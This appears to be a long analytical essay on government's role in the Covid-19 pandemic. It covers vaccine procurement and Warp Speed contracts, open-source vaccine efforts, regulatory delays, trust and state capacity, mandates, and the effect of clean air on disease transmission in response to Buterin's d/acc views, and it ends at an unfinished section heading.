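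The terms varied widely between companies. Moderna received $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development work. In August it won a contract for 100 million doses at $12.25 each, plus $3 a dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by the end of January. The government paid in stages as Moderna met its milestones, so the company had cash to hire people and buy materials months before it had anything to sell. BARDA and the NIH also supported its main trial, which enrolled about 30,000 people. The NIH recruited many of them through clinics it originally organized to test HIV vaccines and other treatments.

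Pfizer took no U.S. government money for development and paid for its own trial and factories. In July it agreed to sell the government 100 million doses at $19.50 each, to be paid only after the FDA authorized the vaccine and the doses arrived. If the vaccine failed, the government could end the agreement at no cost. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine a week before Moderna's.

This comparison is the best evidence that a large company can develop a vaccine quickly without public grants. But Pfizer's partner BioNTech, which had invented the vaccine, received $445 million from the German government to speed up development and expand manufacturing. The vaccine also relied on licensed technology from publicly funded research, as Lalani and colleagues point out. Pfizer already had a buyer for $1.95 billion worth of doses if the vaccine worked. Moderna had no comparable income from other drugs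 and could hardly have run so large a trial that year on the same terms.

Pfizer's independence made it harder for the government to spot production problems. The other five companies let officials into their factories to watch for them, but Pfizer did not. In November 2020 Pfizer halved its production target for the year from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because raw materials had arrived late.

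Global demand strained supplies throughout the industry. Representatives of one Covid-19 vaccine factory told GAO that they had waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that suppliers used to ship within a week. Officials used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make suppliers fill vaccine makers' orders first. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians, and the program asked the military to lend 16 people as quality inspectors. A company with enough money could have done some of this, but it had no legal power to make suppliers fill its orders first.

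The program still missed its production goal. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021. The last stage of delivery was also disorganized. The federal government was much better at buying vaccines than at telling local clinics what to expect, and state officials complained that they often didn't know how many doses would arrive or when. Clinics had nevertheless given almost 148 million doses by late March.

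### Why companies build factories too late

The speed of a vaccination campaign depends heavily on how many factories are ready when the trials end. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, argued that companies have far too little reason to build them early. They estimated that factories and other equipment able to supply an extra billion people a year would be worth $989 per person if ready in April 2021, and $576 if ready in July. Vaccine makers were charging between $6 and $40 to vaccinate a person.

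Suppose a company has an order to vaccinate 100 million people at $20 each. Production costs $10 a person, so it would earn $1 billion before paying for a factory. The factory costs $300 million, and the vaccine has a 40% chance of working. If the company builds at once, it spends the $300 million whatever happens and has a 40% chance of earning $1 billion, for an expected profit of $100 million. Waiting for the trial results raises its expected profit to $280 million, because it then builds only if the vaccine works.

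By Castillo and colleagues' estimates, a three-month delay costs $413 per person, or about $41 billion for a factory of this size. Since the vaccine has a 40% chance of working, the expected loss to everyone else is about $16.5 billion, roughly 90 times the $180 million the company saves by waiting. A government that offered the company slightly more than $180 million to start early would change its decision.

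The $16.5 billion figure depends on a model in which the pandemic costs the world $1 trillion a month. Castillo and colleagues got that number by doubling the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output to allow for deaths and lost schooling. Even if the benefit were only a tenth as large, it would be about nine times the cost of the subsidy.

An advance order doesn't solve the problem unless it covers speed as well as quantity. A company that has promised 100 million doses with no firm deadline can make them in a small factory over two years and receive the same revenue. Castillo and colleagues therefore recommended that governments pay companies to install capacity. This also does less harm to other countries, because new capacity speeds up supply for everyone, while buying priority access to existing capacity delays other buyers' doses.

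This logic doesn't apply to every company, since Pfizer built early with its own money. Pfizer could survive a loss and expected many more orders after the first. But no company had a commercial reason to build enough capacity for the whole world, because the poorest countries couldn't pay much and demand would collapse once most people had immunity.

The economist Alex Tabarrok, one of Castillo's coauthors, thought governments had still spent far too little. In Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), he estimated that they had put perhaps $20 billion into vaccines and trillions into supporting their economies. He calculated that advance orders were worth $2.4 trillion if they had raised the number of people companies could supply each year from two billion to three billion. Nobody knows how much of that increase the orders caused, but they would have been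 a bargain even if they caused only a small part of it.

### How many lives the vaccines saved

Estimates of the lives saved by Covid-19 vaccines differ widely. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) put the number at 14.4 million in the first year, based on officially reported deaths. Because many countries missed deaths from Covid-19, the paper also gave an estimate of nearly 20 million based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) covered a period almost four times as long, but its main estimate was only about 2.5 million, with a range from 1.4 million to 4 million.

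Much of the gap comes from different ideas of what would have happened without vaccines. Watson and colleagues simulated the virus spreading through an unvaccinated world, so they counted people whom the vaccines protected indirectly by slowing transmission. Ioannidis and colleagues used simpler calculations of how many people in each age group caught the virus, how often it killed them and how well vaccination protected them. They also assumed lower death rates. They criticized earlier studies for making strong assumptions and concentrating on the months before the milder Omicron variant appeared.

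Estimates of how many lives a vaccine saved depend on how many people would have caught the virus without it. Suppose a million older people are vaccinated and 300,000 of them catch the virus. It would kill 2% of them if they were unvaccinated, and the vaccine cuts that risk by three-quarters, so 1,500 die. If the same 300,000 would have caught the virus without the vaccine, 6,000 would have died, so the vaccine saved 4,500 lives. If an unchecked epidemic would have infected 600,000 of the million, 12,000 would have died, so the vaccine saved 10,500.

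Watson and colleagues' figure may be too high because frightened people would have stayed home during a worse epidemic, as many did in early 2020. Ioannidis and colleagues' figure may be too low because vaccines did slow transmission for a time, especially before Omicron. The vaccines were worth buying even if the lower estimate is right. HealthDay (2025) reported that it amounts to one death averted for every 5,400 doses. At $20 a dose, that is $108,000 per life saved, and American regulators routinely accept safety rules that cost several million dollars per life saved. The cost per life saved varied greatly by age, because the vaccines prevented very few deaths among children.

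Speed also mattered a great deal. HealthDay reported that 82% of the deaths averted were among people vaccinated before they first caught the virus. A vaccine that arrived a year later would have been too late for many of them.

### Vaccines without patents

In a 2025 essay, Vitalik Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which anyone can download instructions for a vaccine within weeks and make it with equipment found in any modern medical facility. He is unhappy that today's leading vaccine projects are proprietary, because secrecy makes the public less likely to trust them. Several groups tried something closer to his vision during the Covid-19 pandemic.

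The most decentralized vaccine effort was the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative (RaDVaC), a group of Boston-area scientists led by the geneticist Preston Estep. In July 2020 they published a recipe for a nasal vaccine made from short synthetic pieces of viral protein and a substance found in shellfish shells, and anyone could copy it. Estep and his colleagues took the vaccine themselves, as did the Harvard geneticist George Church. Balvi later helped fund the group.

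People were taking RaDVaC's nasal vaccine before Pfizer had started its main trial, but nobody knew whether it worked. This was hard to find out because few people fell ill over the length of a trial, even without a working vaccine. Among about 43,000 volunteers in Pfizer's trial, 162 people who had received a placebo fell ill with Covid-19, fewer than 1% of the placebo group, compared with 8 who had received the vaccine. If 40 friends had taken a useless homemade vaccine, there would have been about a 74% chance that none of them fell ill over the same period, and they might have wrongly concluded that it gave complete protection.

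The scientists at RaDVaC were honest about this uncertainty and charged nothing. Johnny Stine, a less scrupulous biotechnology entrepreneur in Washington State, sold injections of his own untested vaccine in 2020 for $400 or more, and federal prosecutors later charged him. Someone with no training couldn't easily have told the two products apart. Open instructions let a chemist check the ingredients, but a patient also needs someone trustworthy to run a large trial and report the result.

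Corbevax went much further than RaDVaC, with much more help from governments. Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi developed it at Texas Children's Hospital and Baylor College of Medicine, using the same kind of yeast used to make hepatitis B vaccines. They did not patent it, and they relied mainly on philanthropists because Operation Warp Speed didn't support them. Their design drew on an earlier coronavirus vaccine that the NIH had helped fund.

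An Indian company, Biological E, then turned the design into a product. The Indian government helped pay for development and in June 2021 reserved 300 million doses with an advance payment of 15 billion rupees (about $205 million). India's drug regulator authorized the vaccine that December. The company did not need a trial as large as Pfizer's because the regulator let it compare the antibodies of people who received Corbevax with those of people who received an established vaccine. This comparison was possible only because others had already run large trials.

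Corbevax cost the Indian government less than $2 a dose, and clinics gave tens of millions of doses, mostly to children. It is a success for open science. But it arrived a year after the first mRNA vaccines, when most Indian adults had already received another vaccine. It also wasn't completely open, because it contained a proprietary ingredient from the American company Dynavax. A fund for epidemic vaccines, supported largely by governments, had paid to expand production of that ingredient.

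Balvi also supported PopVax, a company in Hyderabad that is trying to make cheaper mRNA vaccines. In 2024 the NIH agreed to sponsor and run the first human trial of PopVax's Covid-19 vaccine. So even a company backed by Buterin's fund turned to a public agency to test its vaccine on people.

| | Main trial | Permission | Large buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | Public money and the NIH's clinics | FDA | US government, paying in stages before authorization |
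| Pfizer–BioNTech | Pfizer's money, after German support for BioNTech | FDA | US government, paying on delivery |
| Corbevax | Biological E, with Indian public support | Indian regulator | Indian government, paying partly in advance |
| RaDVaC | None | None | None |

A project in South Africa tested whether scientists could copy Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine without Moderna's help. Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, but it didn't share its manufacturing methods. With support from the World Health Organization (WHO) and several governments, scientists at the company Afrigen in Cape Town used public information to make a small laboratory batch of a similar vaccine by early 2022. This is encouraging for Buterin's vision, but Afrigen still had to learn how to produce the vaccine reliably in large quantities and then test it. It had no approved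 vaccine when the WHO declared the emergency over in May 2023.

### What governments delayed

Regulators made the vaccines trustworthy, but they also slowed them down. Pfizer applied to the FDA on 20 November 2020. Britain authorized the vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States did, when Covid-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day. Had the United States authorized it nine days earlier, some of the nursing home residents who died that winter would probably have lived. The benefit would have been smaller than the daily death toll suggests, because only a few million doses were ready and protection takes weeks to develop.

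The delay for AstraZeneca's vaccine was much longer. In September 2020, a trial volunteer in Britain developed a neurological illness, and the company paused its trials worldwide. British regulators let the British trial resume within a week, but the FDA didn't let the American one resume until late October. It never authorized the vaccine, although the American government had ordered 300 million doses. Americans had therefore paid for doses they couldn't use, while people elsewhere were dying without them. In April 2021, the Biden administration promised to give up to 60 million of the doses to other countries.

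Caution was sometimes justified. In April 2021, American health agencies paused Johnson & Johnson's one-dose vaccine after learning that six of the about seven million Americans who had received it had developed a rare and severe blood clot. No trial of ordinary size would have detected the problem, but officials found it because doctors across the country reported side effects to a central database. Doctors in Europe had already linked AstraZeneca's vaccine, which used a similar technology, to the same kind of clot.

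The largest avoidable delay may have been in the trials. Pfizer and Moderna had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus in everyday life. In a human challenge trial, scientists instead deliberately infect volunteers who have received either a vaccine or a placebo. Several researchers proposed this in March 2020, and tens of thousands of people offered to take part. But the first study to deliberately expose volunteers to the virus began only in March 2021, in London, and it tested no vaccine. The virus infected 18 of 34 young volunteers, and none became seriously ill.

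At that infection rate, a trial of 100 people could have given useful results. About 26 of 50 volunteers given a placebo would catch the virus, compared with perhaps one or two of 50 given a vaccine that blocked infection as well as Pfizer's prevented illness. Such a trial would take weeks. It would also suit d/acc, because a small group can run a trial of that size but not one of 40,000 people.

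Challenge trials would still have needed government. The British government paid for the London study, and scientists had to produce a safe and consistent dose of virus, find a secure ward and persuade an ethics committee. Results from healthy people in their twenties may not apply to people in their eighties, and only a much larger study can detect uncommon side effects. A regulator would also have had to accept the evidence, which is a case for a more capable regulator with rules worked out before the pandemic.

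Getting trial results earlier would have helped little unless factories had also been ready earlier. If a challenge trial had shown in August 2020 that a vaccine worked, there would have been almost no doses to give. Faster approval therefore makes early public spending on factories more valuable, so people who want less regulation and people who want more public investment have good reason to support each other.

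Officials also influenced how many people the available supply could cover. At the end of December 2020, Britain decided to allow up to 12 weeks between doses so that more people could get a first dose quickly. The United States kept the schedule used in the trials. Castillo and colleagues thought that longer gaps and smaller doses could bring large benefits by stretching supply, much as extra factories would, and recommended studying whether they were medically suitable.

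### Who received the doses

By April 2021 the American government had contracts for 1.2 billion doses, enough to vaccinate about 650 million people if all six vaccines worked, though the country had only about 265 million adults. Ordering extra doses was sensible insurance while nobody knew which vaccines would succeed. But other rich countries did the same, and Lalani and colleagues report that countries with 14% of the world's people bought 51% of the doses sold in advance. By June 2022, only 13% of people in low-income countries had completed a first course of vaccination.

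State capacity made vaccine access worse in some countries. The Defense Production Act moved American orders ahead of foreign ones, and the head of the Serum Institute of India complained in April 2021 that American policy was keeping raw materials from his factories. The institute was the main supplier to COVAX, the international program meant to share vaccines fairly. When infections surged in India that spring, its government effectively stopped vaccine exports for months. Both governments were competently protecting their own citizens, but people in countries without vaccine factories had to wait.

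More manufacturing capacity would have helped people outside rich countries most. In Castillo and colleagues' model, raising capacity from three billion to five billion vaccine courses a year would bring widespread vaccination four months sooner in rich countries and nearly nine months sooner worldwide.

Critics say the American government also bargained poorly over prices and rights. Morten (2023) argues in *The NIH-Moderna Vaccine* that Moderna captured value that the public had created, and proposes better contracts and a nonprofit public developer of drugs. GAO found that five of the contracts would let another manufacturer take over if the company stopped making its vaccine, but not if it merely raised its price. The United States paid Pfizer $19.50 a dose in 2020 and $30.48 for a booster in 2022, although each dose probably cost between $1 and $3 to make.

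During the emergency, Nielsen's case for higher vaccine profits is stronger than Morten's criticism. Suppose the government overpaid Pfizer by $15 a dose on its first 100 million doses. That would be $1.5 billion, or about what the pandemic cost the world every hour by Castillo and colleagues' estimate, so overpaying was a much smaller mistake than waiting would have been. Morten's criticism is more persuasive for the later contracts, because by 2022 the vaccine was plentiful and higher prices could no longer speed up supply.

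### When the funder changes its mind

On 5 August 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. He claimed that mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and flu. The Covid-19 vaccines had become poor at preventing mild infections as the virus changed, but they had protected people well against severe illness. In May his department had already canceled awards to Moderna worth $766 million, mainly for vaccines against bird flu. It also put $500 million that month into vaccines that NIH scientists were developing with a much older technique, based on whole inactivated viruses.

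Buterin had warned that nobody can know who will control a powerful institution in the future. In this case, policy changed even though Donald Trump was president both when Operation Warp Speed began and when Kennedy ended these projects.

Other funders replaced only a little of the money. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which governments and charities support, promised up to $54.3 million for the final trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine, about 7% of what the American government had withdrawn. In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said that the company didn't plan to start new late-stage vaccine trials because official hostility had made the American market too uncertain. In February the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, objecting to the older vaccine that the company had used for comparison. It reversed that decision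 about a week later, after Moderna changed its application.

These events support Buterin's fear of central points of control, although officials didn't need emergency powers to cause them. The US government was the main funder of pandemic vaccines, regulated them and controlled access to the most profitable market, so its change of policy discouraged private investment too. Private companies couldn't easily replace the government's funding because a vaccine for a pandemic that hasn't happened has no paying customers.

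Several independent public funders would be safer than one. Germany supported BioNTech in 2020 without needing US approval. If European and Asian governments each paid for part of the world's reserve of vaccine factories, no single health secretary could close most of it. This would be public provision, but decentralized in the way Buterin favors.

### What the vaccines establish

Without governments, somebody would probably still have made a Covid-19 vaccine. Pfizer had the money and would have found rich buyers. But it would have started without decades of publicly funded research, and its buyers would have had no regulator to tell them which vaccines worked. Moderna would have struggled to pay for its trial. On this evidence, the critics are right that governments got effective vaccines to people sooner, and to many more of them.

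The critics can't use this case to defend every power that governments claimed during the pandemic. Warp Speed bought vaccines and forced nobody to take them. Its main coercive tool, the power to change which orders suppliers filled first, applied to companies, not patients. Vaccine mandates came later, and developing and manufacturing the vaccines hadn't depended on them. Competing private companies did most of the development and manufacturing, and officials were wise to back six of them instead of choosing one.

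Defensive accelerationists can fairly say that a government with these limited tasks fits their principles. They have less evidence for the hope that open-source vaccines will make governments unnecessary. RaDVaC showed that volunteers can produce a vaccine candidate within months, and Corbevax showed that a vaccine without a patent can reach millions of people, but only Corbevax had a regulator's authorization and a public buyer. For the vaccine Buterin imagines for 2042 to reach patients within weeks, a regulator would have to decide years earlier what evidence to accept from a small trial, and several governments would have to keep paying for factories that might stand idle until then.

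## Clean air, disease detection and public trust in the pandemic

Until the first Covid-19 vaccines arrived in December 2020, people could only try to avoid breathing in the virus. Buterin hopes that in the next pandemic, air filters, germ-killing lamps and instant tests will provide most of the protection against infection without anyone giving orders. His critics doubt that enough people would have them unless a government paid for them or required them. Covid-19 also offers evidence about the role of government more broadly, because very different governments faced the same virus at about the same time.

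### Capable governments and Covid-19 deaths

The 2019 Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics and ranked the United States first and Britain second. Within two years, both had some of the highest Covid-19 death rates among rich countries.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, tested whether such scores had predicted estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They first adjusted for differences that governments could do little about. Because an infection is more likely to kill an old person, they calculated what each country's fatality rate would be if all countries had the same mix of ages. They also adjusted infections for winter weather, altitude, crowding and income. Then they compared the adjusted figures with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government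 and society.

Neither the preparedness scores nor the measure of government effectiveness predicted how many people caught the virus or what share of them died. But countries where people trusted the government more had fewer infections, and the link was stronger for people's trust in one another. Bollyky and colleagues calculated that, if trust caused the difference, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 13% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40%.

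The 40% figure should be treated with caution because trusting countries also tend to be more equal and less corrupt, and this kind of comparison can't separate the effects of trust, equality and low corruption. By adjusting for income, Bollyky and colleagues may also have removed part of the effect of good government, since rich countries usually have more capable states. Many of the infection figures for poor countries also come from a model. Burundi, one of the study's examples of a badly prepared country that did well, tested few people.

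A well-prepared country also finds more of its cases, which makes it look worse than a country that misses them. According to *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, authorities worldwide detected only about 7% of infections. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, therefore used age-adjusted excess deaths. If a country's age mix implied 10,000 deaths at American rates and it had 18,000 excess deaths, they gave it a ratio of 1.8, about the world average.

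Among 183 countries, the better-prepared ones had lower ratios. The correlation was −0.39 for the index overall, where −1 would be a perfect inverse match. It was −0.60 for the general effectiveness of government and close to zero for emergency response operations. But the main result disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues switched to excess-death estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*. Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that helps produce the index.

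da Silva, Novaes and colleagues (2023), in *National governance and excess mortality due to COVID-19 in 213 countries*, did use *The Economist*'s estimates, and they found fewer excess deaths in better-governed countries in every year from 2020 to 2022. Despite the title, their main calculations cover between 131 and 143 countries. They combined World Bank ratings for corruption, effectiveness, regulation and the rule of law. Their final calculation didn't hold income constant, so some of what they credit to government may belong to wealth.

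*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to suspect this. The study used only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records, so it didn't need a model to fill gaps. Better-prepared countries had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when advanced economies were compared only with each other, and emerging economies only with each other. The preparedness scores therefore seem to measure a country's general level of development as much as its readiness for a pandemic. The groups were small, though, and the study had to leave out most of the poorest countries, so preparedness may still have helped.

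Comparing places within one country avoids some of these problems. In *State Capacity and COVID-19 Responses*, Auerbach, Lerner and Ridge (2024) scored the 50 American states on results that nearly every government wants, such as literate adults, few murders and few infant deaths. Higher-scoring states had fewer excess deaths between April and December 2020 and vaccinated people faster in early 2021. The governor's party made no clear difference once they accounted for capacity. They also report that restrictions such as stay-at-home orders significantly reduced deaths only in the more capable states. However, poverty is one of their indicators, and poor people were more likely to die of Covid-19 for reasons that had little to do with how well officials worked that year.

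People in well-governed places were generally less likely to die in the pandemic. D/acc's critics can cite this, but they can't say how much of it was due to government. Governments' general competence seems to have mattered more than their plans for epidemics.

A government's competence also didn't protect people from its mistakes. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that China had kept infections to about one per thousand people by September 2021. But when it abandoned its restrictions in December 2022, only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. Researchers later estimated almost 1.9 million excess deaths over two months, while the government had reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals for the first five weeks. Knutsen and Kolvani, of the University of Oslo, argue that state capacity and democracy probably complement each other in both preventing deaths and reporting them honestly.

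### Trust and voluntary caution

Frightened people took precautions before anyone ordered them to. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone-location data to compare nearby American businesses under different local rules. Visits fell by about 60% in spring 2020, and legal restrictions explained only seven percentage points of the fall. This supports Buterin's view that people who know about a danger will often protect themselves. But staying at home is much easier for an accountant, who can work remotely, than for a bus driver.

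Voluntary caution also depends on what people expect of their neighbors. LSE's *When we talk about state capacity to deal with COVID* (2022) reported that even among rich democracies, excess deaths were lower where people trusted one another more. The Nordic countries, which contribute to this pattern, have generous welfare systems as well as high trust. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found a similar link using American surveys from 2002 to 2018. Because those surveys predate the pandemic, a well-managed response can't have caused the trust.

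Sweden relied on advice more than most of Europe did. It kept most shops, restaurants and primary schools open, although it banned large gatherings and visits to care homes. By the end of 2020, its death rate from Covid-19 was around ten times Norway's, but its excess mortality from 2020 to 2022 was among the lowest in Europe. Defensive accelerationists can take some encouragement from that. But Swedes were following advice from a capable public agency that most of them trusted, and they had sick pay if they stayed at home.

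Charities and researchers can also persuade people to take precautions. In a trial covering about 600 villages in Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues gave out free masks and paid people to remind others to wear them. The share of people wearing masks properly rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. The researchers achieved this without threatening punishment, although more than half of people still weren't wearing masks properly.

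### Mask maps in Taiwan

Taiwan is a popular example among people who want technology and democracy to work together. In February 2020, people there were searching for masks, which many shops had already sold out of. On 4 February, a programmer named Howard Wu launched an online map where anyone could report a shop's stock. *Do open data impact citizens' behavior?* explains that the map had little information on some remote areas and that nobody verified the reports.

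Two days later, the government began selling masks through pharmacies in the national health insurance system and published each pharmacy's stock. Private programmers built more than 100 maps and apps on this data, according to the Taiwanese government's *Taiwan platform includes over 100 apps showing mask availability in stores*. g0v, a community of Taiwanese civic programmers, describes citizens as "first responders" who demonstrated a workable solution before the state adopted it, and the order of events supports that description.

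The maps helped people find masks but didn't increase the supply. Taiwan had imported about 90% of its masks, as *Strategies for supplying face masks to the population of Taiwan* notes, and China, which made half the world's supply, now needed masks for its own population. Taiwan's government gave machines to local factories, bought and rationed what they made, and fixed the price. *The Effect of a Name-Based Mask Rationing Plan in Taiwan* reports that capacity rose from two million masks a day in late January to ten million in late February. At first, each resident could buy two masks a week by showing a health insurance card. Without the insurance system, officials would have had no easy way to stop people from exceeding the limit by going to several pharmacies.

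The same system also helped to monitor people. In January 2020 officials linked insurance records to travel records so that doctors could see who had been abroad. Phone companies tracked the phones of people in quarantine, who faced large fines if they left home. In 2022 Taiwan's Constitutional Court ruled that people must be able to keep their insurance records out of research that the records were not collected for. The ruling was a useful check on the state, but it came more than two years after the emergency began.

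Taiwan recorded seven deaths from Covid-19 in 2020. Border controls and quarantine probably did far more than the maps to keep that number low. Bollyky and colleagues found that Taiwan prevented infections well, but that an unusually high share of the people who caught the virus died. Vaccines had arrived late, and many older people were reluctant to take them. By the end of 2022, about 15,000 people had died.

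### How the WHO came to accept airborne spread

On 28 March 2020 the WHO said on social media that Covid-19 was "NOT airborne". Its experts believed the virus traveled mainly in droplets that fell to the ground within a meter or two. If that were true, people would need to keep their distance and wash their hands, and an air filter across the room would do little to protect them.

Part of the mistake was decades old. Many medical textbooks said that only particles smaller than five microns (thousandths of a millimeter) float. Katherine Randall, Linsey Marr and colleagues traced this figure to research on tuberculosis, whose bacteria must reach deep into the lungs to cause disease. Particles of roughly five microns can get that far. But much larger particles, up to about 100 microns, can stay in the air long enough for someone else to breathe them in.

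There was already evidence against the droplet theory. On 10 March 2020 a choir in Washington State rehearsed for two and a half hours. The singers avoided hugs and handshakes, but 53 of the 61 people there fell ill and two died. In July, 239 scientists supported an open letter by Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton that asked health authorities to recognize airborne spread. Within days the WHO accepted that airborne spread was possible in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but it did not clearly use the word "airborne" on its public information page until December 2021. Soumya Swaminathan, its chief scientist at the time, later said the WHO should have acted much earlier. In April 2024 the WHO published new terminology that dropped the old division between droplets and aerosols.

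Buterin's complaint about centralized judgment is strongest here. Many governments and hospitals followed the WHO, so one mistaken theory led people in many countries to spend money on plastic screens and disinfectant instead of ventilation. Independent scientists corrected it, though many of them worked at public universities. Some governments also did better. By March 2020, Japanese officials were telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowded places and close contact. Having many competent authorities that could disagree with the WHO was therefore more useful than having none. Someone also had to turn the correct theory into rules, because a nurse can't redesign her hospital's ventilation on her own.

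### Mandates and backlash

Buterin also argues that compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates caused a backlash that may last for decades. Mandates did increase vaccination in several countries. Alexander Karaivanov and colleagues found that weekly first doses in Canada rose by more than 60% after provinces announced that people would need proof of vaccination to enter places such as restaurants. They estimated that by the end of October 2021 such rules had raised the share of eligible people with a first dose by about eight percentage points in France and twelve in Italy.

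Some evidence of resentment comes from surveys. In 2020, the economist Katrin Schmelz asked Germans whether they would accept measures such as vaccination and a contact-tracing app. People were less willing if the government enforced a measure than if it was voluntary, and the difference was larger among those who distrusted public institutions. Mandates may therefore work worst where governments most need them. However, people who object to a mandate in a survey may still comply if they have to be vaccinated to eat in a restaurant.

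Steven Rains and Adam Richards compared American states that mandated Covid-19 vaccines for some workers with states that banned such requirements. They found that mandates had no clear effect on first vaccinations, and that people in the mandate states later took fewer boosters and flu vaccines than expected. This is some of the best evidence for Buterin's claim, but states that chose mandates differed from the others in many ways.

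Childhood vaccination has also declined. The share of American kindergartners with both doses of the measles vaccine fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25, and in 2025 the country had more than 2,000 measles cases, the most since 1992. Missed appointments, false claims about vaccines and anger about mandates all contributed to the decline, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects. Mandates plausibly reduced public trust, so officials should reserve them for measures with a large and lasting benefit. Where measures that don't depend on public compliance work, such as cleaner air, officials should prefer those.

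### How much coverage clean air needs

A disease's reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. R0 is the value of R when nobody is immune or takes precautions. It was around 3 for the original Covid-19 virus and is often estimated at 12 to 18 for measles.

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin suggested that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate notice of infection by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He concluded that this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. That is only just true at the top of the range for measles, where an R0 of 18 would fall to exactly 1.

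These figures assume that everybody has all the protections. Suppose that each reaches only a share *c* of the population. If better air reaches half of all contacts, for example, the uncovered half of transmission stays the same and the covered half falls to a quarter, so 62.5% remains. Applying the same reasoning to all three gives

R = R0 × (1 − c + c/4) × (1 − c + c/3) × (1 − c + c/1.5)

| Coverage | R if R0 is 3 | R if R0 is 15 |
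|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.04 | 5.2 |
| 75% | 0.49 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Slightly more than half the population would be enough against the original Covid-19 virus, but about 97% would be needed against measles. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes that the three protections work independently and that people mix evenly.

Real coverage would reduce spread less than the table implies, because people who buy one protection tend to buy the others. If the same half of the population had all three and the other half had none, R for the original virus would be about 1.6, not 1.04. If the two halves also rarely met, the virus would spread among the unprotected people almost as if nobody had any protection. Filters that a public program installs in the poorest schools first can therefore reduce spread more than the same number installed in homes and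 offices that are already well protected.

In Vitalik Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, air filtering is widespread, but only 60% of people wear a mask when a tester detects the virus and stay home if infected. If filtering reached everyone and the early warnings worked for that 60%, transmission would fall by a factor of 6.7. That would easily stop the original Covid-19 virus, even without stronger immune systems, but it would not stop measles.

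The factor of 3 for early warning also depends partly on income, because a cook who learns from a pocket tester that she is infectious may still go to work if she would otherwise miss the rent. In British surveys during the pandemic, only about 43% of people with symptoms said they had fully isolated. If early warning achieved its factor of 3 only among that share of people, it would cut overall transmission by a factor of about 1.4. Paid sick leave can raise the share. Stefan Pichler and colleagues estimate that when Congress gave many workers emergency sick leave in 2020, each state where people gained new rights to it had around 400 fewer reported cases a day than it would otherwise have had.

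### Trials of filters and ultraviolet light

The oldest evidence for cleaning the air is among the most impressive. William Wells, an engineer, put ultraviolet lamps near the ceilings of classrooms around Philadelphia, where they killed germs in the air above the children's heads. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13% of susceptible children caught the disease in schools with lamps, compared with 54% in schools without them. This fourfold difference in illness doesn't necessarily mean that the lamps cut transmission fourfold.

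Later trials in rural New York and suburban London were disappointing. Many of the children in New York rode to school on crowded buses without lamps. The lamps could work perfectly and still prevent few infections because the children were catching them elsewhere.

Researchers got clearer results when they controlled the air completely. Rod Escombe and colleagues piped air from a hospital ward in Lima to guinea pigs on the roof. Tuberculosis infected 35% of the animals when the ward's ultraviolet lamps were off, compared with 9.5% when they were on. Newer lamps produce far-UVC, a shorter wavelength that seems much safer for skin and eyes, so people can use it throughout an occupied room. These lamps removed more than 98% of airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber in Britain, but the experiment didn't test whether they prevent illness.

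Evidence from schools during Covid-19 is encouraging but does not come from randomized trials. Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues studied more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region, where the regional government had paid for some mechanical ventilation systems. Students in the 316 classrooms with these systems had a 74% lower risk of infection, which is close to Buterin's factor of 4. But schools that applied for ventilation may have been more careful in other ways, and the estimate is based on only a few outbreaks in the ventilated rooms.

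Two recent randomized trials in Australian care homes found much smaller benefits. In one, 135 residents had either a working air purifier or a dummy in their bedrooms, then switched partway through. They had fewer infections with the working purifier, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the other, researchers put ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of four homes. The main comparison showed no clear benefit, although a secondary analysis suggested about 12% fewer infections. Each trial treated the air in only bedrooms or only shared areas, so residents still spent much of the day breathing untreated air.

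Buterin's factor of 4 is therefore plausible for a building with clean air everywhere, but nobody has shown it for a whole population. If better air cut transmission by a factor of only 1.5, all three measures together would reduce it by a factor of 6.75. Even at full coverage, a disease with an R0 of 15 would have an R of about 2.2.

### Getting clean air into buildings

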